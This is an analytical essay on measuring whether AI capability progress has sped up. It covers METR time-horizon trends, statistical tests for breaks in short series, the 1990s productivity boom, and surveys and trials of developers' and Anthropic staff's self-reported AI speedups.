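The charts can't rule out an S-curve with a later turning point. If METR would notice a horizon that had fallen to half of what the exponential predicts, then the current horizon of 40 hours is still less than half the ceiling, so the ceiling is above 80 hours. That is a weak limit, because if 40 hours is a quarter of the ceiling, the turning point would come in about six months. Sceptics are right that a long run of exponential growth doesn't guarantee more of it, but they could have made the same argument in any earlier year, and so far it would have been wrong each time.

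The sceptics have a stronger argument if they claim only that progress has not sped up since 2024, rather than that it has slowed. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizons of public models therefore seem to be growing about as fast as they were before the supposed inflection point of late 2025. Epoch AI's public index is consistent with this. The main evidence against it is the roughly doubled pace at Anthropic that Mowshowitz and others report from METR's assessment, which relies partly on unreleased models. However, the steady doubling time does not prove that the pace is steady, because the tasks differ, the highest estimates are very noisy, and a doubling time calculated over several years can hide a recent change.

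The human task times are another weakness. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too. If experts overestimate the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, a task rated at 40 hours really takes 20. Progress from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to that level would then be 1.9 doublings instead of 2.9. Over a year, that means doubling every six months, which is close to the old pace, instead of every four.

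Nobody has shown that the estimates are biased in this way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain: counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, so only an error that grows with task length would support the sceptics. The one such error that ErnestScribbler could not test would make the true trend steeper than the estimate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look shorter than they should.

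A doubling of the time horizon may also mean different things at different points on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range before 2025, so the correction makes earlier progress look smaller and, if anything, strengthens the case that progress sped up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

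Lewis (2026) makes a more radical objection in *General capability*: nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each additional unit always means the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without one, whether progress is speeding up depends on the choice of axis. A time horizon that doubles every four months is a straight line on a logarithmic chart but an ever-steeper curve on a linear chart in minutes. The objection counts equally against claims that progress has sped up and claims that it hasn't. It matters less for narrower questions, such as when AI will be able to do a month of programming, because there the unit is what we want to know about.

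### Work that a computer can't mark

Sceptics also argue that, whatever the shape of the curves, the speedup may be limited to work with checkable answers, as Epoch AI also warns. METR found in earlier work that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

In its November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by having them design evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. These tasks are reasonable stand-ins for parts of research that can't be graded automatically, such as deciding which experiment is worth running and whether an argument holds up.

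Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts much less dramatic change than *AI 2027*. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Newsroom America reports that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The tests also showed progress in evaluation design. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though METR still wouldn't use its designs. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to show whether models are improving at this kind of judgement faster than before. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown an acceleration in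 judgement, but they can't yet rule one out.

Companies' data on their own work give the sceptics more support. Naam puts the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The slow growth of OpenAI's horizon from June to October comes closest to direct evidence against a speedup in ordinary research. But if one task in five fails because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to a file, the 80% horizon will stay very short however capable the model is. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, so they can be improving quickly at long tasks even if they are still too unreliable to do short ones unsupervised.

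### What would count for the sceptics now

Time horizons measured during 2027 should show fairly clearly whether the acceleration has lasted. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, by November 2027 the best models will be able to do tasks that take people about ten working weeks. If it returns to doubling every seven months, it will be a little over three weeks. If November 2026 was the turning point of an S-curve, it will still be under two weeks. These outcomes are far enough apart to distinguish even with METR's wide confidence intervals, provided METR has enough tasks of that length and has timed people on some of them. A levelling off on the present tasks alone would be weak evidence of a slowdown if models could already do nearly all of them.

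A horizon of ten weeks would rule out a slowdown by then, but it would not show that progress had sped up since 2025. That would require the doubling time to shorten on a fixed set of tasks. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months while Anthropic's index fell back to its old slope, the sceptics would have a strong case that the pace set in 2024 never changed for long.

To test judgement, METR could give old and new models the same evaluation-design task every six months and have researchers score the results without knowing which model wrote them. If the scores barely moved through 2027 while coding horizons kept doubling, the speedup would be confined to work that can be checked. That would make it much harder to argue that AI will soon take over research, because people would still have to choose the experiments.

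## How to detect a change of slope in a short series

People who argue about the pace of AI progress fit their curves to very few data points. Ge and colleagues used 15 models, and Anthropic used only eight for its trend up to Claude Opus 4.6. Economists face the same problem with growth rates, and since 1960 they have developed tests for what they call structural breaks. These tests can detect a change of slope in a series as short as an AI company's, but only if the change is large, and only some months after it happens.

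### One line or two

Suppose 24 models have come out over four years, and somebody suspects that progress changed pace when the first reasoning model appeared. The economist Gregory Chow devised a test for cases like this, where the tester knows the date in advance. First fit one straight line to all 24 scores and add up the squares of the distances by which the scores miss it. Then fit one line to the models before the date and another to those after it, and add up the squared misses again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better than luck would explain:

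F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ and S₂ are the totals for one line and for two, n is the number of models, k is the number of extra parameters, and m is the number of parameters in the two-line version. A line has a height and a slope, so k is 2 and m is 4. If S₁ is 130 and S₂ is 96, then F is 17 ÷ 4.8, or about 3.5. If there were no break, F would be at least that high about 5% of the time, so this result just reaches the usual standard of significance.

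A jump in level alone could produce that result, because the second line may start higher but have the same slope. A test for an inflection point has to compare two parallel lines with two lines whose slopes can differ, a model with only one extra parameter.

The 5% figure also holds only if the date was chosen independently of the scores. Testing the date where a chart seems to bend is in effect testing every date and keeping the best one. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false break 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

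Richard Quandt proposed calculating F for every possible break date and taking the largest value. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum gets by chance. For a straight line, it has to reach about 5.9 to be significant at the 5% level, so the invented break is not significant if its date was chosen by looking at the chart.

In *Structural Breaks* (2012), a set of lecture slides, Hansen searched a model of quarterly US growth from 1960 to 2011 for a break and got a maximum test statistic of 27, on a related scale. If the date had been fixed in advance, chance would produce a value that high about once in 3,000 tries. Andrews's method, which allows for the search, puts it at about once in 125. When Hansen simulated many series without a break, a value that high came up about once in nine tries. He concludes that the search finds far too many breaks in small samples, such as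 his own of around 200 quarters. Andrews's tables also assume that the explanatory variables don't drift, which is false of calendar time, so simulation is safer for trend lines.

The usual advice is to leave the first and last 15% of the series out of the search, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. In January 2026, programmers were saying that something had changed in November 2025. In a record that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, the last 15% covered about five months, so the standard search would have excluded November. Andrews devised a test for the end of a series, which compares how far the newest models fall from the trend line with how far every equally long run of earlier models does. With 20 earlier models and 4 new ones, there are 17 such runs, so the new models must deviate more than all 17 to reach the 5% significance level.

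Even when a break seems likely, its date can be uncertain. Hansen's best estimate for the growth series was the end of 1980, but one method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982 and another from 1981 to 2011. So it is not very surprising that Epoch AI's dates for the speedup of 2024 are six months apart.

There may also be more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for this case, and a simple version is to find the best single break, split the series there and test each part again. AI progress has two candidate breaks, 2024 and late 2025, and a search for a single break would find at most one of them. But each split leaves fewer data points to test, and splitting Anthropic's eight models would leave only about four on each side.

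### Penalties and predictions

Another approach is to give each curve a score that gets worse with every parameter. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(S / n) + p ln(n)

S is the sum of the squared misses, p is the number of parameters, and a lower result is better. In the invented example, using two lines lowers the first term by 24 × ln(130/96), or 7.3, while each extra parameter adds ln(24), or 3.2. If the date was known beforehand, the second line adds two parameters and a penalty of 6.4, so two lines are narrowly better. If the date was chosen from the scores, it counts as a third extra parameter, which raises the penalty to 9.5 and makes one line better.

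The choice of break date also affects the estimated size of the break. At Mythos Preview, starting the new trend one model later more than doubled Anthropic's estimate of its speedup. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the later speedup could have the same problem. If someone chose October 2025 as the break date after seeing Anthropic's scores, the interval is too narrow unless the calculation allowed for that choice.

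Comparing curves by how well they predict held-back models, as Epoch AI did, requires no penalty for extra parameters. Epoch AI used BIC only to decide whether its bending line should bend at all. It also left out one model at a time, or a consecutive block of a tenth of the days, to see whether the best curve would change. This check is useful because in a short series one unusual model can decide the outcome. The drawback of prediction is that a six-month forecast made in April can't be scored until October.

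### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose models' scores rise by 14 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles to 28. Scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and six models appear each year at regular intervals. Suppose also that an analyst already knows the old slope and the date of the break, which makes the change easier to detect. The analyst fits a separate line to the new models and waits for it to become clearly steeper than the old one.

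The standard error of the new slope, which is the typical size of the error in it, is σ divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)². Here σ is the scatter and t − t̄ is each model's distance in time from the middle of the new period. If r models a year arrive over T years, there are rT of them, and their average squared distance from the middle is about T²/12. So

standard error ≈ σ √(12 / (rT³)).

The new line is two standard errors steeper than the old when the change in slope, Δ, is twice this amount, which happens at

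T ≈ (48σ² / (rΔ²))^(1/3).

With σ = 2, r = 6 and Δ = 14, T is 0.55 years, or between six and seven months. Detecting the change therefore takes at least four new models.

Even then, the chance of seeing a difference of two standard errors is only about half, because random error is as likely to flatten the new line as to steepen it. A four-in-five chance requires a wait of about eight months. The table shows how other changes to the example affect the original figure.

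| Change to the example | Wait for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 months |
| Three models a year | 8.3 months |
| Scatter of 4 points | 10.4 months |
| Slope rises by half, to 21 | 10.4 months |
| Slope rises by a tenth, to 15.4 | 30 months |

Detecting a change of slope takes longer still when its date is unknown. At the 1% level, Hansen's figures imply that searching for the date raises the threshold from about 2.6 standard errors to 3.5, which adds roughly a fifth to the wait. Related models can also deviate from the trend for the same reason, so three releases built on one unusually good base model provide less evidence than three independent readings.

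Making the new line start where the old one ended cuts the wait to about four months, but it makes a one-off jump look like a change of slope. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend. If the next models had kept that lead and improved at the old pace, the joined line's slope after four months would have been about 25 points a year too high. Todd was right that spring to say a single model should barely change the best guess about the trend.

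Anyone who announced an inflection point from test scores in January 2026 had only one or two new models, too few to measure a slope. By the end of October, when METR finished its work at Anthropic, thirteen months had passed. With the example's scatter and release rate, the standard error would have fallen to 2.5 points a year. The reported change, from 15 points a year to 29, is more than five times that, so METR had waited long enough to detect a doubling. The remaining doubts about Anthropic's speedup concern things the formula leaves out, such as the difficulty of the tests and the choice of models.

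### A test with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their index would reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose in a straight line until a certain date and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. From these models they generated benchmark scores, and they tried to recover the change from the scores alone. They fitted a line with one bend to the best models, choosing the bend's date to give the best fit, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the new slope to the old exceeded a threshold.

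With moderate noise, a doubling was detectable within two to three months when all the models had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did, so a speedup at one company should take longer to find in data for the whole industry. Oddly, larger accelerations were hardly easier to detect than smaller ones.

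Two to three months is much quicker than the six to seven in the worked example, but that speed comes with frequent false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. The threshold is applied to the estimated ratio without accounting for its uncertainty. Soon after the supposed break, the estimate of the new slope is mostly noise, which can easily double it.

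Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress really doubled in some period, and that the method never misses a real doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, the chance that the doubling is real after an alarm is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. The alarm is more likely to be false than true, but it is still worth investigating, as Ho and colleagues recommend. They describe the method as fairly ad hoc and suggest replacing it with better statistical methods.

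On real scores, their estimated ratio for April 2024 was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so by their own rule they had detected no speedup. Epoch AI's more careful comparison later found a clear speedup in 2024. A fixed threshold therefore summarises the evidence poorly. A ratio of 1.95 with a narrow interval would be much better evidence of a speedup than 2.5 with a very wide one.

### The choice of scale

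All these tests look for departures from a straight line, so Lewis's objection about the choice of axis applies to them too. If a time horizon doubles every four months for two years, from 1 hour to 64, it gains 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. A test would find a large speedup in the hours but none in their logarithms. The choice of measure also affects how large a real break appears. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The annual multiple rose by a factor of 3.3, but the slope in logarithms rose by a factor of only log 10 / log 3, or 2.1.

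An index like the ECI has the same problem because it has no natural unit. Each unit of capability adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark, so steady growth in the index is exponential growth in the odds. No experiment can show which scale measures "real" capability.

Ho and colleagues convert the index into time horizons, which are easier to interpret. By their formula, the slope before April 2024 corresponds to a doubling time of about 6.4 months, and the slope after it to about 3.3 months. But the close fit between the two measures shows only that they agree with each other.

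A sharp change of slope is less sensitive to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given moment by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A gradual upward curve can become a straight line on another scale. But with only six models a year, analysts can't measure the slope just before or just after a date. They have to average over a year or so on each side, and over that long a period the choice of scale affects the ratio. The best protection is to choose a scale on which earlier progress was a straight line, to do so before looking at the recent models, and then to keep to it.

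### Ceilings and the choice of models

A few faulty questions in a test can change whether progress appears to have slowed or sped up. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 90%, 94% and 96% on the same test. If a perfect model would score 100%, the simplest form of the ECI's formula gives capability gains of 0.55 units and then 0.43, so progress slowed. But if 3% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, the highest achievable score is about 97%, and the gains become 0.89 and then 1.12, so progress sped up.

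The newest tests cause a different error. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores come from the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how hard these tests are. A model that then does fairly well on one will look more capable than it is. Later results should correct the estimate, but by then people may already have announced a break in the trend.

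The choice of models also matters. Many charts include only models that set a record, and record scores tend to reflect luck as well as ability. With a scatter of 2 points, the highest scorer of three equally good models will land about 1.7 points above its true level on average, and the highest of six about 2.5 points above. More frequent releases can therefore raise the record slightly even if progress hasn't changed. The effect here is less than a point, far too small to explain a doubling at Anthropic.

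Bunched releases can distort the fitted line more, because an ordinary fit gives every model the same weight. If a company releases five versions of one strong model in a month, that month counts five times. To avoid this in one of the four sets of data points it tried, Epoch AI joined each record to the next with a straight line and used the daily values along it.

Unreleased models, which raised the estimate for Anthropic, need careful dating. If companies typically finish a model three months before releasing it, a chart that dates old models by release and the newest ones by completion would place the newest points three months too early. At 14 points a year, they would be 3.5 points above the trend even though progress had not changed. Dating every model the same way removes the problem.

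### The American productivity boom of the 1990s

An insider may notice a speedup before the data show it. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, believed that computers were making American workers more productive. But the first official estimates showed annual growth in output per hour falling from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Revised data now show growth rising from 1.6% to 2.5% over the same period.

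Greenspan (1996), in the October speech *Technological advances and productivity*, considered whether all the activity might be "mere wheel spinning". He doubted it for two reasons. Statisticians could count tons of copper, but they had no good unit for software or medical care, so they were probably missing some of the output. New technology also takes time to raise productivity. Electric motors did little for manufacturing for a generation, because factories had been built tall and narrow to suit steam engines. Bad measurement would mean that a speedup had already happened, while a lag would mean that much of it was still to come.

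Greenspan persuaded his colleagues not to raise interest rates, and inflation stayed low. Later revisions raised the estimates of productivity growth. In 1999 the national accounts began to treat software as investment, which raised measured output. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares successive estimates of average growth from 1989 to 1995. The estimate was 0.89% in September 1996, 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026. A steeper earlier slope, by itself, makes a later speedup look smaller. Anthropic's speedup would shrink in the same way if, as METR thinks possible, the company's earlier scores were too low.

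Professional forecasters took years to accept that productivity growth had changed. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that official bodies published at the time. The Congressional Budget Office put long-run growth at 1.3% in early 1995, 1.2% in 1997 and 1.8% in 1999, then raised it to 2.3% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2001, before settling at 2.2%. The delay was understandable, because growth varied from year to year by about as much as the trend had shifted.

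Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes such forecasts very well. Each year, the estimate of the trend moves 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure. After a lasting change in growth, an estimate that follows this rule takes between five and six years to get halfway to the new rate. Even in data up to 2003, the evidence for a break depended on the series. The p-value, the chance of a result this strong if there were no break, was about 10% for nonfarm businesses and about 1% when farms were included.

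*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001), published five years after Greenspan's decision, used the newer tests to date changes in productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. According to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, the series was monthly and ran from 1947 to 2001, or about 650 readings.

Insiders are not always more reliable than charts, and the same committee had heard similar stories before that proved too optimistic. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) reviews the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings. In July 1984 the head of the Boston Fed reported that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from new equipment. The staff kept their forecast of 1.25% a year, and the decade's average turned out to be 1.4%. When Greenspan asked in 1992 whether growth might be higher than forecast,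 the staff reminded him of that disappointment. This time they were too cautious, and they failed to forecast the speedup of 1995.

The anecdotes were wrong in the 1980s and right in the 1990s, and people who heard them at the time had no reliable way to tell which were right. Greenspan had better evidence. He later recalled that wages and profit margins had both been rising while prices stayed under control, which implied that workers were producing more per hour. That inference did not depend on the productivity statistics he distrusted. A similar check on AI progress would have to avoid both benchmark scores and the impressions of company staff.

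### A checklist for a claimed break

- **The date.** Find out whether the analyst chose it before seeing the scores. If not, the break has to pass the stricter test for an unknown date, or the models released since the claim have to follow the new line.
- **The wait.** Count the models and months after the break. Fewer than four models or six months is too little to establish even a doubling, and a rise of a tenth takes years.
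- **The jump.** Check that the new line could start at its own height. If it had to join the old one, the "faster pace" may be one unusually good model.
- **The fragile model.** Remove the best recent model and move the break by one release in each direction. If the ratio changes from 2 to 4, or to 1, the series is too short.
- **The scale.** See whether earlier progress was straight on the scale in question. If it was already curving upwards, a test for a break will probably find one.
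- **The tests.** Look for scores close to the maximum, and for new tests that few models have passed. Ask for the result without them.
- **The models.** Make sure that the analyst selected and dated models in the same way on both sides of the break.
- **The false alarms.** Ask how often the same method finds a break in simulated data that has none. At a rate of 38%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real break by 2.6 at most.

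## How well staff judge their own speedup

Test scores show a change of pace only after several months, so people who use a new model every day might notice it sooner, if they can judge their own speed well. METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates of how much AI helped them with measurements of the same people at work. On average, the participants were wrong about whether AI helped at all.

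### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a study that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks that needed doing in open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had shortened the tasks by about 20%.

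The slowdown is out of date, because these developers used tools from before the coding agents of late 2025. Their misjudgement still matters, since people estimate their speedups in much the same way today. But it's hard to know how much to discount a larger claim. Someone who reports a fourfold speedup believes that a 100-minute job now takes 25 minutes. In the trial, the true time was about 1.5 times the estimate. Applying that ratio gives 37 minutes, or a 2.7x speedup. The trial's error can also be expressed as a gap of 39 minutes on a 100-minute job. Adding that gap gives 64 minutes, or a 1.6x speedup. The trial doesn't show which correction is right, or whether either still applies.

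Even a timed record is little help to one person judging their own speedup. A participant who commented on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* got a personal estimate from the researchers that ranged from 200% slower to 40% faster. Jobs differ too much for a few of them to show whether AI helped, and most people have only their memory of such jobs to go on. The same developer suspected that outside the study, many of the gains from AI had been lost to time on social media. While a prompt was running, it was tempting to look at something else and keep looking long after the answer had arrived. Few people would count those minutes when estimating how long a job took.

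### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, begun the previous August with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new ones, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

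METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any issue that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose such a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and four take two hours each with AI and 20 without. Together, the ten take 20 hours with AI and 92 without, a speedup of 4.6x. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show no speedup.

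METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

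The refusals show that developers expected AI to help, but they don't prove a large speedup, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping. People may also prefer working with AI because it is less tiring. One developer, complaining about effort as much as time, compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### When a true answer misleads

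The developers in the first trial were wrong about their own speedup. According to METR, they don't seem to have changed which tasks they did because of AI, so "faster" had a clear meaning, and the measurements contradicted their estimates. But even an accurate report of a speedup can mislead if readers think it measures something else. Coding agents have made this ambiguity much more common because they change what people choose to work on.

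METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and makes changes to a program. Each document takes an hour, and each change takes five hours by hand or one hour with AI. The engineer needs some of each, and METR takes the value of a day's work to be the square root of documents × changes. The engineer gets the most value from an eight-hour day by spending four hours on each kind of work, with or without AI.

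| | Documents | Changes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Day with AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This engineer's speedup depends on which tasks are measured. The old day's work took eight hours without AI and would now take 4.8, a speedup of 1.67x. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take 24 by hand, a speedup of 3x. An engineer who estimates how long last week's work would have taken without AI will truthfully report 3x, even though the value of a day's work has risen by a factor of only 2.24.

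The value gain must lie between the other two figures. With AI, the engineer could do the old mix of work 1.67 times over in one day, so AI is worth at least as much as a day 1.67 times as long. Without AI, the engineer could match the new day's work exactly by working three times as long, so AI is worth at most as much as a day three times as long.

The gap can be much wider when AI greatly speeds up an unimportant task. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours, or 10% of the working week, on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 90% of the week, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The academic can honestly report a 3.9x speedup even though the website is almost all they gained.

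Some of the work at Anthropic probably fits this description. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had not assigned an engineer to spend four years on them, so they presumably added less value than four years of its engineers' usual work.

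Experiments can work the same way. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more of them. If researchers used to run the most promising experiments first, the extra ones are worth less on average, though one may occasionally be a breakthrough.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also mislead researchers who don't rely on people's opinions. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated from chat records that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people used it for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR objects that their task categories are broad. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person without speeding up the rest of a translator's work, and people bring it the jobs it does best.

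All of this assumes that people know where AI helps them. If they are as wrong as the developers were in early 2025, they may shift time to work that AI slows down. The value gain could then be smaller than even the figure for the old tasks.

### What 349 technical workers answered

In METR's early 2026 survey, people's answers depended heavily on the question. The same people reported a median speedup of 3x but a gain in value of only 1.4x to 2x, and METR had expected an even wider gap. To measure value, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR had worded the first and third questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but the results differed noticeably, so people also struggle with the estimate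 itself.

METR's survey sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may have unusually strong views on AI. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

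METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they corrected for the known tendency to overestimate, though it isn't confident. It's also possible that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work, so their lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

METR also examined the seven people who put the increase in value at 10x or more on at least two questions, and it did not confirm a tenfold gain for any of them. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed more output rather than more valuable output. It could not judge the remaining two. METR was relying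 partly on its own impressions, and valuable work isn't always public.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR gives this little weight as evidence of a large gain, because the answers varied enormously and the employer usually gets most of the benefit when an employee produces more.

### From twofold to twelvefold at Anthropic

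Anthropic's published figures for its own staff have risen steeply. They come from different groups, who answered different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 people, all heavy users | Gain in productivity | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Could it soon replace an entry-level researcher? | 15 thought it less likely than not after follow-up; one gave no direct answer |
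| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | Output compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | Median about 4x |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff who reacted to informal Slack polls | How much faster it made them at their own work | About 12x on average |

In a discussion on wunan's page on the forum LessWrong, one writer suspected that the twofold figure was inflated, and another cited METR's first trial as a reason not to believe it. The median for value in METR's later survey was similar, which makes 2x look less strange, but both figures are self-reported and could be wrong in the same way.

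The fourfold figure caused a larger dispute. In an April post, Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not said what it had asked its staff. "Productivity uplift" could mean that AI is as useful as making everyone work four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many similar employees, which is much less useful because they have to coordinate. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. People also quote the share of work that AI does, but programmers aren't necessarily ten times as productive when AI writes 90% of the code. The post's author guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as making everyone work about 1.55 times as fast, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put that speedup closer to 1.5x than 4x.

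Anthropic has since said that its question asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless, which METR calls the old tasks. If staff answered that question literally and accurately, 4x would be a lower bound on the gain in value. METR guesses that respondents think about their present tasks instead, which would make 4x too high. Anthropic expects the true figure for March was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times as fast as they could without AI.

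The twelvefold figure has the weakest basis. Staff voted by adding emoji reactions to messages in Slack, the company's chat system, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see the reactions, so early votes may have influenced later ones. An average can also be much higher than the typical answer. For example, if eight people say 4x and two say 44x, the average is 12x.

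A 12x speedup is also hard to believe for old tasks. Someone who used to work a 40-hour week would now have to finish the same work in three hours and 20 minutes. If four of the 40 hours went on meetings that AI does not shorten, the speedup could not exceed 10x even if AI did everything else instantly. For new tasks, 12x is quite plausible. Someone who spends half the week on things that would take 23 times as long by hand, and half on things that AI does not affect, would need 12 weeks to do the same work without AI.

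Cotra thinks the twelvefold figure is surprisingly close to her estimate of about tenfold. But hers would apply to everything researchers do, including thinking and talking. If staff were describing only the work they now give to AI, the two numbers are close by coincidence.

Anthropic asked a new question of a new group each time, so the rise from 2x to 12x could come from changes in the surveys. If it had kept asking the same people the same question, the rise would be better evidence than any single figure. A person who always doubles the true speedup would report 4x when it is 2x and 12x when it is 6x, so the reported threefold rise would be right even though both figures were too high.

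Anthropic also has some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't fully explain the increase. But employees may adopt a tool when they have a lot of work that suits it, and more code is not necessarily more progress. By August, AI agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, which suggests that people's attention now limits how much useful work they get from agents.

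This evidence makes a substantial speedup at Anthropic likely, but gives little reason to favor 4x or 12x over a much lower figure.

### Why one survey may have understated AI's abilities

Unlike the polls about speed, the February survey on Opus 4.6 served as Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. Most of the criticisms in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concern features that could have made the model look less capable than it was.

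The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, even though that difference matters a lot when the ability is dangerous.

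Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, so it could find only mistakes that overstated the risk.

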